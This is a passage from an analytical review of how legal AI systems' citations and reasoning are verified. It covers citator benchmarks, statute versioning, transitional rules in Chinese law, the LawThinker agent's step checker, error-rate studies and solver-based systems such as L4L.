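No independent comparison of this size seems to have followed. LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard’s® Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite®* (2025) reports a newer study, but LexisNexis ran it and sells Shepard's, and more analysis is not necessarily more accurate.

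### Language models as citators

Demir and Canbaz used Hellyer's judgments to test whether language models could classify how a later decision treated an earlier one. They left out pairs of decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree, and pairs whose later opinion they could not get from CourtListener. The models labeled each pair first from a set of five broad labels and then from a set of 16 narrower ones. If Hellyer had accepted several labels for a pair, any of them counted as correct.

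Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad labels, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the narrow ones, with 67.7%. Even a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65% on the broad labels.

The most important label for a lawyer is "invalidated", and Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned it to 21 of the 30 pairs where it belonged. The model also recognized only five of the ten neutral citations. Nearly every pair in the data involves negative treatment, whereas most citations in ordinary opinions are neutral or favorable, so the test can't measure how often a model would raise false alarms in everyday use.

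Some of the errors were debatable. In one pair, the later court refused to follow a precedent because its rule led to "unintended and inequitable results". The model chose "criticized", but the answer key had "not followed". In another pair, a court corrected a claimant's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model wrongly reported that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself. Demir and Canbaz write in one place that the models saw only the paragraphs about the precedent, but elsewhere that they saw the full opinion. If the models saw only those paragraphs, they did not have to find the relevant passages themselves.

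*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on the full text of Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled an earlier case. The test used 236 pairs of cases, and the median opinion was about 17,600 words long. An older benchmark, *LegalBench* (2023), had used only short excerpts.

When asked which cases the opinion overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct answer for 73.3% of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71.2%. One model that read *Payne* named *South Carolina v. Gathers*, a 1989 decision that *Payne* also overruled, but missed *Booth*. GPT-5 did much better on recent opinions, with 82% correct for those since 1954 and 35% for those before 1882, though the older group had only 17 opinions.

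The models then received the names of both cases and had to answer whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always "yes". GPT-5 scored 75.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 42.4%, but Gemini would be the safer checker. It answered "unknown" for 131 pairs and "no" for just five, while GPT-5 answered "no" for 55. An "unknown" prompts the lawyer to read the opinion, whereas a wrong "no" lets an overruled case pass as good law. Both models scored 100% when asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but that takes only a comparison of dates.

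These tests give the model the later decision that undermined the precedent, which a citator would first have to find. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) comes closer to a citator's task by asking a model to label plain-language claims about Supreme Court law as supported, refuted or overruled. GPT-4o got 60.0% right from memory and 57.4% with web search, while labeling every claim "supported" would have scored 56%. This is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4o is old and only 43 of the 500 test claims were overruled, but it does suggest that unrestricted web search is a poor substitute for a citator. The benchmark also has no label for rulings that Congress has overridden by statute.

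### Which version of a statute

A statute usually keeps its article numbers when its text changes. For example, Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% for 2018, 31% for 2019, 28% for 2020, 26.5% for 2021 and 25% from 2022. A point-in-time database stores each version with its start and end dates, and returns the one in force on a given day. The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada publish statutes this way, according to *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark on Thai law. Germany has no official, public, machine-readable database of this kind, so Prior and colleagues had to use a private website.

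Building the versions of a law takes care, because legislatures often pass amendments as instructions to change particular words. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which language models applied such instructions to the old text. The models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

Once the versions of a provision have been collected and the relevant date is known, choosing the right version is close to mechanical. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 32,436 versions of French tax provisions and asked eleven models 209 questions about amounts and rates on stated dates. The models answered 2.7% correctly on average when given only the current text of the right article, and 98.3% when given a search that covered all versions and selected by date.

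The first figure is low because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that no model could answer from memory, and in all but one case the current text didn't contain the answer. It therefore doesn't mean that ordinary tools get 97% of tax questions wrong. The second figure is the informative one, though 84% of the questions also gave the article number.

Prior and colleagues found smaller gains on questions that needed more legal reasoning. On 113 German cases governed by an older version of a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 got the outcome fully right in 35% of them from memory and 64% with web search. It reached 81% when the system took the date from the question and removed every version of the law not in force on that date. With web search, the models did markedly worse on events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favor recent pages.

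### Finding the date that counts

Real disputes involve several dates, and the law decides which one matters. When a new statute replaces an old one, the rules for this are called transitional provisions. China's Supreme People's Court issued a set of them for the Civil Code in December 2020. Events before 1 January 2021 generally fall under the old law, but the Code can apply to them if it better protects the parties' rights or if the old law had no rule on the point. If the parties made a contract before that date and the dispute is about performance after it, the Code applies. A database can return both versions of the contract rules, but someone has to identify what the dispute is about to know which version applies.

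Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested this on Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Their benchmark has 51,956 judgments, half decided under the Code and half under the older statutes. A model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that applied. Huang and colleagues compared its list with the provisions that the court had cited:

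> score = provisions named in the correct version ÷ all provisions named by the model or the court

Each run used 100 cases of each kind, and the results are averaged over four runs. A second test of the old-law cases added a reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the new law applies to them retroactively, but gave no rule for choosing between the old and new law. The table shows four of the nine models, each at its highest reasoning setting.

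| | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 23.7% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 13.5% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 1.4% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 9.2% | 39.4% |

The models did well when tested on the law directly but often failed to apply it to cases. Given the text of a provision, they correctly identified whether it came from the Code or an older statute 88% to 100% of the time, and they answered over 80% of abstract questions about the transitional rules correctly. In the cases, most of their errors were citing the Code where an older statute governed. Newer models have narrowed the gap, but the best old-law score among them was 41%, from GPT-5.6 Sol.

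The reminder is easy to add and clearly useful, but Huang and colleagues tried it only on old-law cases. It may have made the models better at choosing between old and new law, or just more willing to cite old law. If the latter, scores on new-law cases would fall. The even split between old-law and new-law cases may also overstate how often old law applies in practice. The problem will come up regularly in litigation over events from years ago, but less often in a tool for current questions.

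### What a database can settle

A database can settle questions that have recorded answers, such as when a provision took effect, whether the legislature formally repealed it, and whether a higher court reversed a judgment. It can also store which courts' decisions bind which other courts, but this depends on the kind of claim. Kirschenfeld notes that when a federal court hears a claim under state law, the state's own precedents bind it. A program therefore has to identify which law governs the issue before it can look up which decisions are binding, and in *Mata* the governing law was itself in dispute.

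Recognizing an implied overruling takes judgment, because the later court hasn't said that it is overruling anything. Oklahoma's highest criminal court, for example, reasoned that *Payne* had implicitly overruled the rest of *Booth*, and upheld a death sentence that three of the victims' relatives had recommended to the jury. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016), holding that only it can overrule its own precedents and that lower courts must follow what remains of *Booth* until it does. A citator entry that marked *Booth* as simply overruled would have supported the Oklahoma court's mistake.

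Similarly, a court can strike down one clause of a statute while the printed code stays the same. Whether the other clauses remain in force often depends on whether the legislature would have wanted them without the invalid one.

Checking persuasive weight is the least mechanical step. A citator can count how many courts have followed a decision, but a judge who isn't bound by it can still disagree. Castel, for example, didn't have to follow Ross.

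## Checking every step inside a legal agent

The checks described so far start from a citation in a finished answer. An agent can also check its sources while it works, before a wrong one affects the rest of its reasoning. Yang and colleagues make the fullest case that software can verify every stage of this work with LawThinker, a Chinese legal agent they presented in February 2026. LawThinker answers questions from the public, drafts complaints and defenses, and plays the judge in simulated trials.

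### LawThinker's loop

The agent repeats four steps until it considers its information sufficient, and then answers:

1. Search. When the model notices a gap in its knowledge, it calls one of seven search tools. These can find articles in a collection of 55,347 provisions, suggest related articles or criminal charges, find similar cases, and fetch document templates or court procedures.
2. Check. A controller program intercepts the result and starts a module called DeepVerifier, whether or not the model asks for it. The module receives the agent's latest reasoning, the search result and the conversation so far. It assesses whether the information is accurate, whether it is relevant to the facts and whether the agent is following the right procedure.
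3. Decide. The agent reads the assessment and accepts the result, revises its reasoning or searches again with a different query.
4. Store. The agent and DeepVerifier save confirmed articles and key facts in a memory, so that the agent can reuse them later in the conversation.

Yang and colleagues make the check mandatory because models are poor at reviewing their own work. A model that has made up an article can't detect the error from memory, since the same memory produced the article. It also tends to treat what it has already written as settled.

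However, the loop doesn't check all of the agent's reasoning, because Yang and colleagues define a step as the reasoning that leads up to one search. No check runs when the agent applies the law to the facts and draws a conclusion after its last search, or when it answers without searching. DeepVerifier has to run after each search, but the model inside it chooses which of its six tools to use, and the agent chooses what to do about the result.

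### Database checks and model judgments

One of the six tools, the Law Article Content Check, looks up an article's official text, so it can catch invented and misquoted articles without relying on the model's knowledge of the law. The tool takes an article's name but no date, so it returns whichever version the database holds.

The Fact-Law Relevance Check addresses a harder question, whether an article of law applies to the facts. It is another call to a language model, with instructions on what to consider. Yang and colleagues describe the instructions in terms of the four elements of a crime in Chinese law: who acted, their state of mind, what they did and what protected interest they harmed. These elements suit a theft case but not a contract dispute.

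The other tools fall in between. One compares a criminal charge with an article of law, and a program could do much of that using the dictionary of charges and articles in LawThinker's database. Two more check a document's format and the order of a trial, both of which have fixed templates. The sixth only rewrites search queries. None of them tests whether the conclusion follows from the law and the facts, which some builders use a solver to check.

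DeepVerifier runs on the same base model as the agent, with a different prompt. Yang and colleagues argue that the separate prompt stops DeepVerifier from inheriting the agent's assumptions. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the prompt includes the agent's reasoning. A new prompt also can't correct the model's mistakes about the law. If the model misunderstands a legal article when it writes, it will probably misunderstand it the same way when it checks. Yuan and Wang avoided some of this problem in their citation audit by using a checker from another company.

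The memory can make a mistaken approval worse. Once DeepVerifier has stored an article as confirmed, the agent can reuse it in later rounds without a new search, and so without another check.

### Results in simulated cases

Yang and colleagues tested LawThinker mainly on J1-Eval, a benchmark from *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025). It has 508 environments, built from real Chinese legal materials, in which the agent talks to simulated people. They come from only 322 documents, because each of 93 civil judgments supplies three environments, one each for drafting the complaint, drafting the defense and conducting the trial. Another 69 environments are criminal trials, and the remaining 160 are consultations that draw on articles by legal experts.

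In a trial, the agent plays the judge. It has to take the parties through the required stages, collect the facts and give a judgment. The cited-law score is based only on exact matches between the articles cited in that judgment and those the real court cited.

LawThinker ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The same model also played the other people in the simulation. The table compares LawThinker to Qwen3-32B without tools and to two agents, ReAct and Search-o1, that had LawThinker's search tools but not its checker. ReAct alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. Search-o1 searches when it is uncertain and analyzes what it finds.

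| | No tools | ReAct | Search-o1 | LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge questions | 59.6 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 64.1 |
| Format of complaint | 71.4 | 50.1 | 53.3 | 87.7 |
| Format of defense | 30.8 | 41.2 | 42.7 | 81.4 |
| Civil judgment | 16.7 | 21.6 | 20.5 | 28.5 |
| Cited law, civil court | 17.3 | 20.8 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Criminal charge | 69.6 | 75.4 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Cited law, criminal court | 33.9 | 34.5 | 39.5 | 40.4 |

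Yang and colleagues report that LawThinker improves 24% over direct reasoning, in which a model answers without tools, and 11% over agents with a fixed workflow, such as ReAct. These figures match differences in points between average scores. But the 24-point lead is over the average of nine models, eight of them smaller than Qwen3-32B. LawThinker's lead over Qwen3-32B itself is about 12 points.

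The largest gains are in document format. J1-Eval gives a document zero for format if its sections are in the wrong order, so a tool that compares a draft with the template can greatly raise this score. The two format scores account for more than half of LawThinker's average lead over Search-o1.

LawThinker leads Search-o1 on cited law by 2.0 points in civil court and 0.9 in criminal court. Each of the 69 criminal cases accounts for about 1.4 points, so the criminal-court lead is less than one case. LawThinker did clearly better on the civil judgment itself, and its scores fell in all six task types when Yang and colleagues removed DeepVerifier. The checker therefore seems to help, but there is little evidence that it helps the agent cite the right law.

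The cited-law scores are also low, at 23.2 and 40.4, partly because of the base model and the difficulty of running a whole trial. In the test by Huang and colleagues, which supplied the facts and claims, four newer models scored 70% to 84% on a similar measure for cases under the current Civil Code. Jia and colleagues had earlier tested Claude 3.7 without LawThinker's tools, and it scored 41.1 for cited law in criminal court, slightly above LawThinker. Comparisons between studies are rough, though. Qwen3-32B scored only 22.9 in the run by Jia and colleagues, eleven points less than in the one by Yang and colleagues, who used a different model to play the other people and allowed longer trials.

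### Article 985 or Article 122

Yang and colleagues illustrate the need for checking with the question of whether a man who has paid child support can get the money back after discovering that the child isn't his. A model that answers directly and LawThinker both answer yes, so a test of the final answer would pass both. But the first model cites Article 985 of the Civil Code, while LawThinker cites Article 122. According to Yang and colleagues, Article 985 does not apply, and the model cited it only because the words "unjust enrichment" matched.

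Unjust enrichment is a benefit that one person gains at another's expense without a legal basis. Under Article 122, the person who lost out is entitled to restitution. Article 985 gives the same right in similar words and then lists three exceptions. The payer can't recover a payment that fulfilled a moral duty, a debt paid before it was due, or a debt they paid knowing they had no obligation to do so.

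The wording of both articles covers the claim. In *民法典不当得利返还责任体系之展开*, a paper on restitution under the Code, the legal scholar 陈 calls Article 985 the general clause on unjust enrichment. Article 985 is in the Code's book on contracts, but in the part on quasi-contracts, which are obligations that arise without an agreement. This weakens one argument for LawThinker's choice, which is that Article 985 is in the book on contracts and child support isn't a contract.

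Article 985 is arguably the more useful citation, because the payer could lose under its exceptions. If he knew all along that the child wasn't his, the mother could rely on the third exception. She could also argue that he had a moral duty to a child he had raised. A lawyer who read only Article 122 would see neither defense. Even a successful claim may not recover everything. 陈 notes that when someone has overpaid maintenance, other legal systems often readily accept that the recipient no longer has the benefit.

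The verdict that Article 985 does not apply is therefore doubtful. If it is wrong, LawThinker's check rejected a good citation, and Yang and colleagues present that rejection as a success. A lookup could not have settled the question, because both articles exist and are in force. Deciding whether an article applies takes legal judgment. On the related question of which articles a French court had applied, two trained annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they read.

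The same difficulty affects the cited-law score in J1-Eval. If a court cited Article 985 and the agent cites Article 122, the agent gets no credit, even if a lawyer would accept either. The low scores partly reflect this strictness.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

*LexAgentHallu*, a benchmark released by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues in September 2026, measures how often agents make errors on the way to an answer. Its 3,414 questions on Chinese law come from existing benchmarks and recent bar exams. It distinguishes 27 types of error. Nineteen are legal errors, such as citing "Article 1300" of a Civil Code that has 1,260 articles, leaving out a decisive exception or confusing the parties. The other eight are process errors, such as settling on a conclusion before reading all the facts, contradicting an earlier step, calling the wrong tool or reading a date of 2018 as 2008.

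For each question, a language model used the verified answer to write a checklist of possible legal errors, and legal experts corrected the checklist. Another model, acting as judge, read the agent's whole record, including its searches and intermediate reasoning, and marked each type of error as present or absent. The judge saw only what the agent wrote, so the results don't show whether the written reasoning reflects how the agent reached its answer.

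Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and agent designs. Each combination made at least one error in 89% or more of its runs. The table compares one of the designs, LawThinker, with ReAct. Each figure is the share of runs with at least one error of a given kind.

| Base model | Legal errors, ReAct | Legal errors, LawThinker | Process errors, ReAct | Process errors, LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
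| GPT-5.4 | 90.3% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 88.1% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.5% | 90.6% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 89.1% | 73.9% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.4% | 94.4% | 82.3% | 93.1% |

With GPT-5.4, LawThinker had process errors in far fewer runs than ReAct, but legal errors in about as many. The other models did no better with LawThinker, or did worse. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, had process errors in 93% of runs with LawThinker and 82% with ReAct. One likely reason is that a weak model also checks its work poorly, and a second round of reasoning gives it more chances to contradict itself or misread a result.

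The share of runs with at least one error is a crude measure because a run with one error counts the same as a run with ten. Zhou and colleagues also measured what share of the applicable error types appeared in each run. For legal errors, this share fell from 30.2% with ReAct to 27.9% with LawThinker for GPT-5.4, and from 27.9% to 25.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. LawThinker may therefore remove a few legal errors from a run without removing all of them. All three Qwen models got slightly worse on this measure too.

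The comparison only partly tests LawThinker's design. Zhou and colleagues removed its memory and moved the checking tools to a second pass over the answer, whereas the original checks after every search. ReAct also had the checking tools and could use them at any point. The results are therefore better evidence about how to organize checking than about whether to check.

Zhou and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the 1,872 questions with a fixed answer, such as multiple-choice questions. On average, 68% of the correct answers had at least one legal error in their reasoning, and 37% had at least one process error. The share with legal errors ranged only from 61% for GPT-5.4 with ReAct to 78% for Qwen3.5-9B with LawThinker, while the share with process errors ranged from 7% to 85%.

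Checking each step matters because a lawyer files the reasons along with the answer. If a brief reaches the right result by relying on an article that doesn't apply, the other side can attack it, and a client who uses the same reasoning in the next case may get the wrong result. Accuracy on exam questions is a poor measure of this risk.

The rate in everyday use is probably lower than 68%. For most of the fixed-answer questions, Zhou and colleagues kept a question only if six other models had each failed it in all four attempts. On questions that hard, a larger share of the correct answers will be lucky guesses, which often come with bad reasoning.

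The judge's own mistakes also add up. Its decisions agreed with those of legal experts 86.9% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 95.1% of the time. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the error types that were absent, and those mistakes were independent, 62% of error-free runs would get at least one false flag across the 19 legal types. False flags could therefore account for a good part of the 68%, but they are unlikely to explain the results as a whole, since the average run triggered more than a quarter of the applicable legal types.

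The figures also cover only Chinese law and agents that run on a single model. Zhou and colleagues did not test systems in which several agents argue a case or review each other's work, and they expect newer models to behave differently.

Nearly every run had a legal error when the agent wrote an open-ended case analysis, compared with about 81% of runs when it gave a shorter answer predicting a judgment. The rate also varied by area of law, from 95% in criminal procedure, which has many deadlines and required steps, to 65% in legal theory.

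### Ten steps with a checker

A simple calculation shows why builders want to check each step. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and makes an error in 5% of them. If the errors are independent, the share of runs without any error is

> 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Now add a checker that catches four errors in five, and suppose the agent corrects every error it catches. The error rate falls to 1% per step, and the share of clean runs rises to

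> 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

A checker that misses a fifth of all errors would thus reduce the share of flawed runs from 40% to 10%, but this calculation leaves out false alarms. If the checker also flags 10% of the correct steps, and the agent replaces one in five of those steps with a wrong one, the error rate per step is about 2.9% and only 75% of runs are free of errors.

It also assumes that the checker is equally good at catching every error. A checker built on the same base model as the agent has the same blind spots. It may catch slips, such as a misread date, but miss errors that come from incorrect legal information in the model. If half of the errors are slips, and the checker catches 80% of those but only 20% of the rest, it catches half of all errors and 78% of runs are clean.

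A test with planted errors can hide this problem. If someone changes a correct article number at random, a model that can recall the right article will detect the change. The errors that matter in practice are the agent's own, and these are more likely to occur in areas where the checker also lacks the right information.

Errors also cluster. Zhou and colleagues measured this with lift, which compares how often two errors appear in the same run with how often they would if they were independent:

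> lift = share of runs with both errors ÷ (share with the first × share with the second)

A lift of 1 means the errors are unrelated. Wrong deadlines and wrong advice on how to appeal had a lift of 2.82, so they appeared together almost three times as often as chance would predict. The highest lift Zhou and colleagues report, 7.07, was for mistakes about the rank of legal sources and confusion between rival legal doctrines. They infer that such errors have a shared cause. Some of the clustering may reflect the subject of the question, since an agent can make both procedural mistakes when answering a question about appeals but may have no chance to make either when answering one about copyright.

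Clustering makes the unchecked agent look better than the simple formula suggests, and makes a checker that shares the model's mistakes look much worse. Suppose a fifth of runs depend on a rule that the model gets wrong. These runs average two and a half errors each, and the others have none. The average error rate is still 5% per step, but 80% of runs are clean even without a checker. A checker that gets the same rule wrong corrects none of the bad runs, so the share of clean runs stays at 80%.

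In other cases, an early check is more useful than the formula implies. When an agent picks the wrong article at the start, its later steps may follow logically from that choice, and a checker that tests each step against the one before will find nothing wrong. Catching the first error prevents the ones that follow. This is the best argument for LawThinker's practice of checking right after a search, provided the checker can recognize the wrong article.

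### Two other approaches

In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on Hong Kong court cases to check steps in legal reasoning, instead of giving the same model a new prompt. Their system identifies the points in dispute, reasons about them step by step and gives each step three scores, for whether it is correct, whether it advances the argument and whether it could lead to the right judgment. If the lowest score is below 0.5, the system assigns the step to one of eight types of error and applies a remedy for that type, such as looking up the statute, tracing the facts or recalculating damages with a program.

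To create training labels for potential, Shi and colleagues had a model continue the reasoning from a given step many times:

> potential = continuations that reach the court's actual decision ÷ all continuations

This measure needs no human labels, but it scores steps by the results they lead to. A step that cites the wrong article can score well if most continuations still reach the court's result, as with the child-support question, where either article leads to "yes". A sound step can score badly if the court decided a close case the other way. The separate correctness score limits the first problem, since the lowest score counts. However, GPT-4 assigned the correctness scores, by comparing each step with the facts and the court's reasoning.

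On 160 steps labeled by hand, the trained checker was right 85.7% of the time and GPT-4 83.5%. The difference is three or four steps, too few to show that the training helped. Shi and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, so we can't tell how many bad steps the checker missed and how many good ones it rejected.

Checking and correction had a larger effect on outcomes, raising the share of Hong Kong cases in which the system correctly predicted whether the court had supported the plaintiff's claim from 74.5% to 80.3%. With an ordinary language model as the checker, the share was 78.1%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the special training. The cases were also easier than a lawyer's would be, because GPT-4 had used the court's reasoning and judgment to expand the descriptions of the facts, so that they contained enough to reach the same result. Shi and colleagues screened the descriptions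 for ones that gave away the outcome, but the relevant facts had still been selected in advance, unlike those in a client's account.

*Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, October 2026) trained an agent to search better instead of adding a separate step checker. A Lawyer agent decides what evidence is missing, whether to look for statutes or past cases, and when it has enough. An Assistant agent retrieves and ranks the sources, and a Judge agent writes the answer. Pang and colleagues trained only the Lawyer, first on example searches and then with rewards for correct answers, well-formed queries and evidence that supported the answer. The Lawyer reconsiders what is still missing after each result, so some checking remains, but the model that planned the search does it.

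On two Chinese benchmarks, Legal-R1 averaged 60.3, compared with 54.7 for the same small model with the same search system but no training. Nearly all of this gain came from the example searches, which alone brought the score to 60.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, scored 66.5 without searching. These scores measure only final answers, not whether the steps became more reliable.

Letting the agent decide when to stop searching seemed to help. On one benchmark, it scored 57.4, compared with 54.0 when limited to exactly one search and 54.7 with exactly three, although those versions also had different instructions. It used one or two searches for simple knowledge questions and three or four for consultations and reasoning. With the extra work, it processed roughly twice as much text as an untrained version.

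Pang and colleagues also tested the search on its own, with 769 questions that each depended on a known provision. It found the provision 81% of the time, compared with 78% for a standard keyword search. In the other 19% of cases, a checker like DeepVerifier would receive only the wrong provisions. It could reject all of them and make the agent search again, or mistakenly accept one that looked relevant.

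## Turning statutes into logic that a solver can check

LawThinker uses a language model to check whether a law applies to the facts, so its checker can make the same mistakes as the agent. To get a proof instead, some builders write the rule and the facts as logical statements and run a solver, a program that mechanically checks whether a set of statements is consistent or implies a conclusion. This is the strongest form of step verification because the step from premises to conclusion no longer depends on a language model.

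### A rule, an exception and three facts

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, describe a case that shows how this works. Sofia pays for a fitness app called PulsePath and wants to move her data to a competitor. Article 20 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to receive their data in a machine-readable format. In simplified form, Sofia has this right if PulsePath processes her data under a contract with her and by automated means, unless using the right would harm the rights of others. As a logical statement, the rule is

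> Right ↔ Contract ∧ Automated ∧ ¬HarmsOthers

where ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The facts are three more statements:

- Contract: PulsePath processes the data to provide Sofia's paid subscription.
- Automated: PulsePath's computers do the processing.
- ¬HarmsOthers: handing over the data would not harm anyone else's rights.

To test whether Sofia has the right, the solver adds the opposite claim, ¬Right, and searches for a way to make all five statements true. None exists, because the three facts make the right-hand side of the rule true, so Right must be true, and this contradicts ¬Right. The solver reports that the statements are unsatisfiable, which proves that Sofia has the right.

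Now suppose that the model encoding the facts writes ¬Contract because Sofia is leaving PulsePath. This is a mistake, since PulsePath processed the data under the contract. But the rule now makes Right false, so when the solver adds Right to the statements, it again finds them unsatisfiable. It has proved that Sofia has no right to her data, and this proof is as valid as the first one.

If the model had written the rule with "if" instead of "exactly when", the wrong fact would have left the solver unable to prove either answer. Statutes don't always make clear whether a list of conditions is complete, so the encoder often has to choose between the two.

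### What the proof guarantees

A solver guarantees that the conclusion follows from the encoded premises. It does not guarantee

- that the encoded rule matches the statute,
- that the facts are true, or
- that the encoder has read a term such as "reasonable" correctly.

A solver can't check whether the encoded rule governs the case. In *Mata*, a solver given New York's three-year limit would have marked Mata's suit as timely.

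The guarantee still lets a reader who trusts the solver skip the inference and check only the premises, which saves a lot of work when a rule has many conditions and exceptions. But checking the premises means comparing the logical statements with the statute and the evidence, and few lawyers can read such statements easily.

### L4L, step by step

Chen, Cai and colleagues built a system of this kind for Chinese criminal law in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025). They called it L4M in November 2025 and L4L in a March 2026 revision. The system uses Z3, a solver that handles numbers as well as true-or-false statements.

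Before the system sees a case, language models translate the criminal code and official interpretations of it into logical constraints. Chen and colleagues test these on decided cases and repair them if the results differ widely from the real outcomes. L4L then handles a case as follows:

1. Two opposing agents read the case. One acts as prosecutor and aims for a conviction, and the other acts as defense lawyer and aims for an acquittal. For each suspect, both extract facts and propose statutes.
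2. Another model translates their output into typed statements, with set fields for the actor, the action, the conditions and so on. It turns vague quantities such as "large amount" into numbers.
3. The solver tests whether each proposed article can apply to the facts, and discards those that can't.
4. For the remaining articles, the solver tests which clause fits. The clause determines the range of possible sentences.
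5. If the statements conflict, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting ones. The translating model revises them, and the solver runs again.
6. A judge model writes the judgment and picks a sentence within the range, with similar cases as guidance.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the case of Gong Qiang, who sold MDMA for 1,000 yuan and later turned himself in. Article 347 of the criminal code sets harsher penalties for larger amounts, and the solver tested the article's clauses from the most to the least severe. Gong's amount was below the 20-gram threshold, so only the lowest range of up to three years in prison applied. The judge model's suggested sentence was about one year, close to the real one, compared with two years from a model without the solver.

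The case description gives the amount as 10 grams, but both agents recorded 6. The error made no difference here because both amounts are under 20 grams. If the threshold had been 8 grams, the error would have put Gong in too low a range, and the solver would have certified the result. Opposing agents can catch a fact that one side has slanted, but not a number that both get wrong.

L4L's test is also weaker than the proof in Sofia's case. It selects a clause that is consistent with the facts, even if they don't prove that the clause applies. Suppose a clause covers armed drug trafficking and the case file doesn't mention weapons. If the encoding leaves the weapons field open, the armed clause is consistent with the facts. Because the solver starts with the most severe clause, a missing fact could then count against the defendant. L4L gives each field a default value to avoid such gaps, so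 the result depends on whether the defaults are right.

The revision step carries a similar risk. A model can resolve a conflict by changing a correct fact instead of fixing a wrong one, and the solver will accept either change.

### How well L4L works

Chen and colleagues used three datasets: LeCaRDv2, which contains 55,192 Chinese criminal cases; LEEC, which labels the facts for each suspect; and a set of cases with deliberately altered facts. They compared their system with general-purpose models, two Chinese legal models, and a GPT model with retrieval. The table shows the main results of the November version. General provisions cover matters such as surrender and repeat offending, while specific provisions define the offenses. Sentencing error is the average difference, in months, between the predicted and actual sentences.

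| | General provisions, F1 | Specific provisions, F1 | Sentencing error | Sentencing error, correct statutes supplied | "Valid" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 70.0% | 24.7 | 20.5 | 93.0% |
| GPT with retrieval | 15.0% | 65.0% | 25.3 | 24.1 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 16.7% | 69.7% | 19.6 | 14.9 | 64.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.0% | 69.0% | 16.0 | 16.3 | 91.0% |
| L4L | 35.0% | 75.0% | 17.3 | 12.1 | 94.1% |

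L4L was best at picking statutes, mainly because it proposed fewer that didn't apply. Its precision on specific provisions was 78%, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, at about the same recall. On sentencing, Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better than L4L when the systems had to find the statutes themselves, but L4L had the lowest error when they were given the correct statutes. On the altered cases, L4L identified 56.3% of the statutes affected by the change, only slightly more than DeepSeek v3's 55.9%.

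The "valid" column is weak evidence. A sentence counts as valid if it falls within the statutory range and the statutes, facts and sentence pass the solver's consistency check. The column therefore partly measures agreement with L4L's own encoding of the law, and an error in that encoding wouldn't lower the score.

Chen and colleagues also tested L4L with parts removed. Without the defense agent, the sentencing error rose from 17.3 to 20.0 months. Without the solver, it rose to 25.3 months, and F1 on general provisions fell to 15.0%. But the results without the solver, including the figure for specific provisions, are identical to those for GPT with retrieval. If the two are the same system, the comparison shows the effect of everything L4L adds to retrieval, not of the solver alone.

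In *Which Changes Matter?* (May 2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues presented a successor, LexGuard, which runs on GPT-5.2. They measured sentencing error with a formula that gives more weight to large errors. GPT-4o was off by 32.8 months, GPT-5.2 by 14.5 and LexGuard by 12.7, so switching to the newer model reduced the error far more than adding the solver and agents did. But LexGuard was much better than GPT-5.2 alone at telling similar statutes apart. Where easily confused statutes were relevant, it picked exactly the right ones in 88.7% of cases, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.2.

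Without its solver, LexGuard scored 61.0% on specific provisions, below the 69.9% that GPT-5.2 scored alone in the same test. The solver matters in this design, but part of its benefit seems to come from removing the agents' bad suggestions.

Chen and colleagues also added misleading text to cases, such as irrelevant expert opinions and statutes that don't apply. These attacks succeeded 49.9% of the time against LexGuard and 56.3% of the time against GPT-5.2. A solver offers little protection here because language models still select which facts to encode from the text.

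### Translating statutes by hand

People wrote statutes as programs long before language models existed. In 1986 researchers published the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a logic-based programming language. In 2020 Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme released SARA, a dataset of nine sections of the US federal tax code and 376 invented cases, all translated into Prolog by hand. Given these translations, a Prolog program solves every case. Catala, a language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced in 2021, lets programmers write legislation the way lawmakers usually do, as general rules with exceptions.

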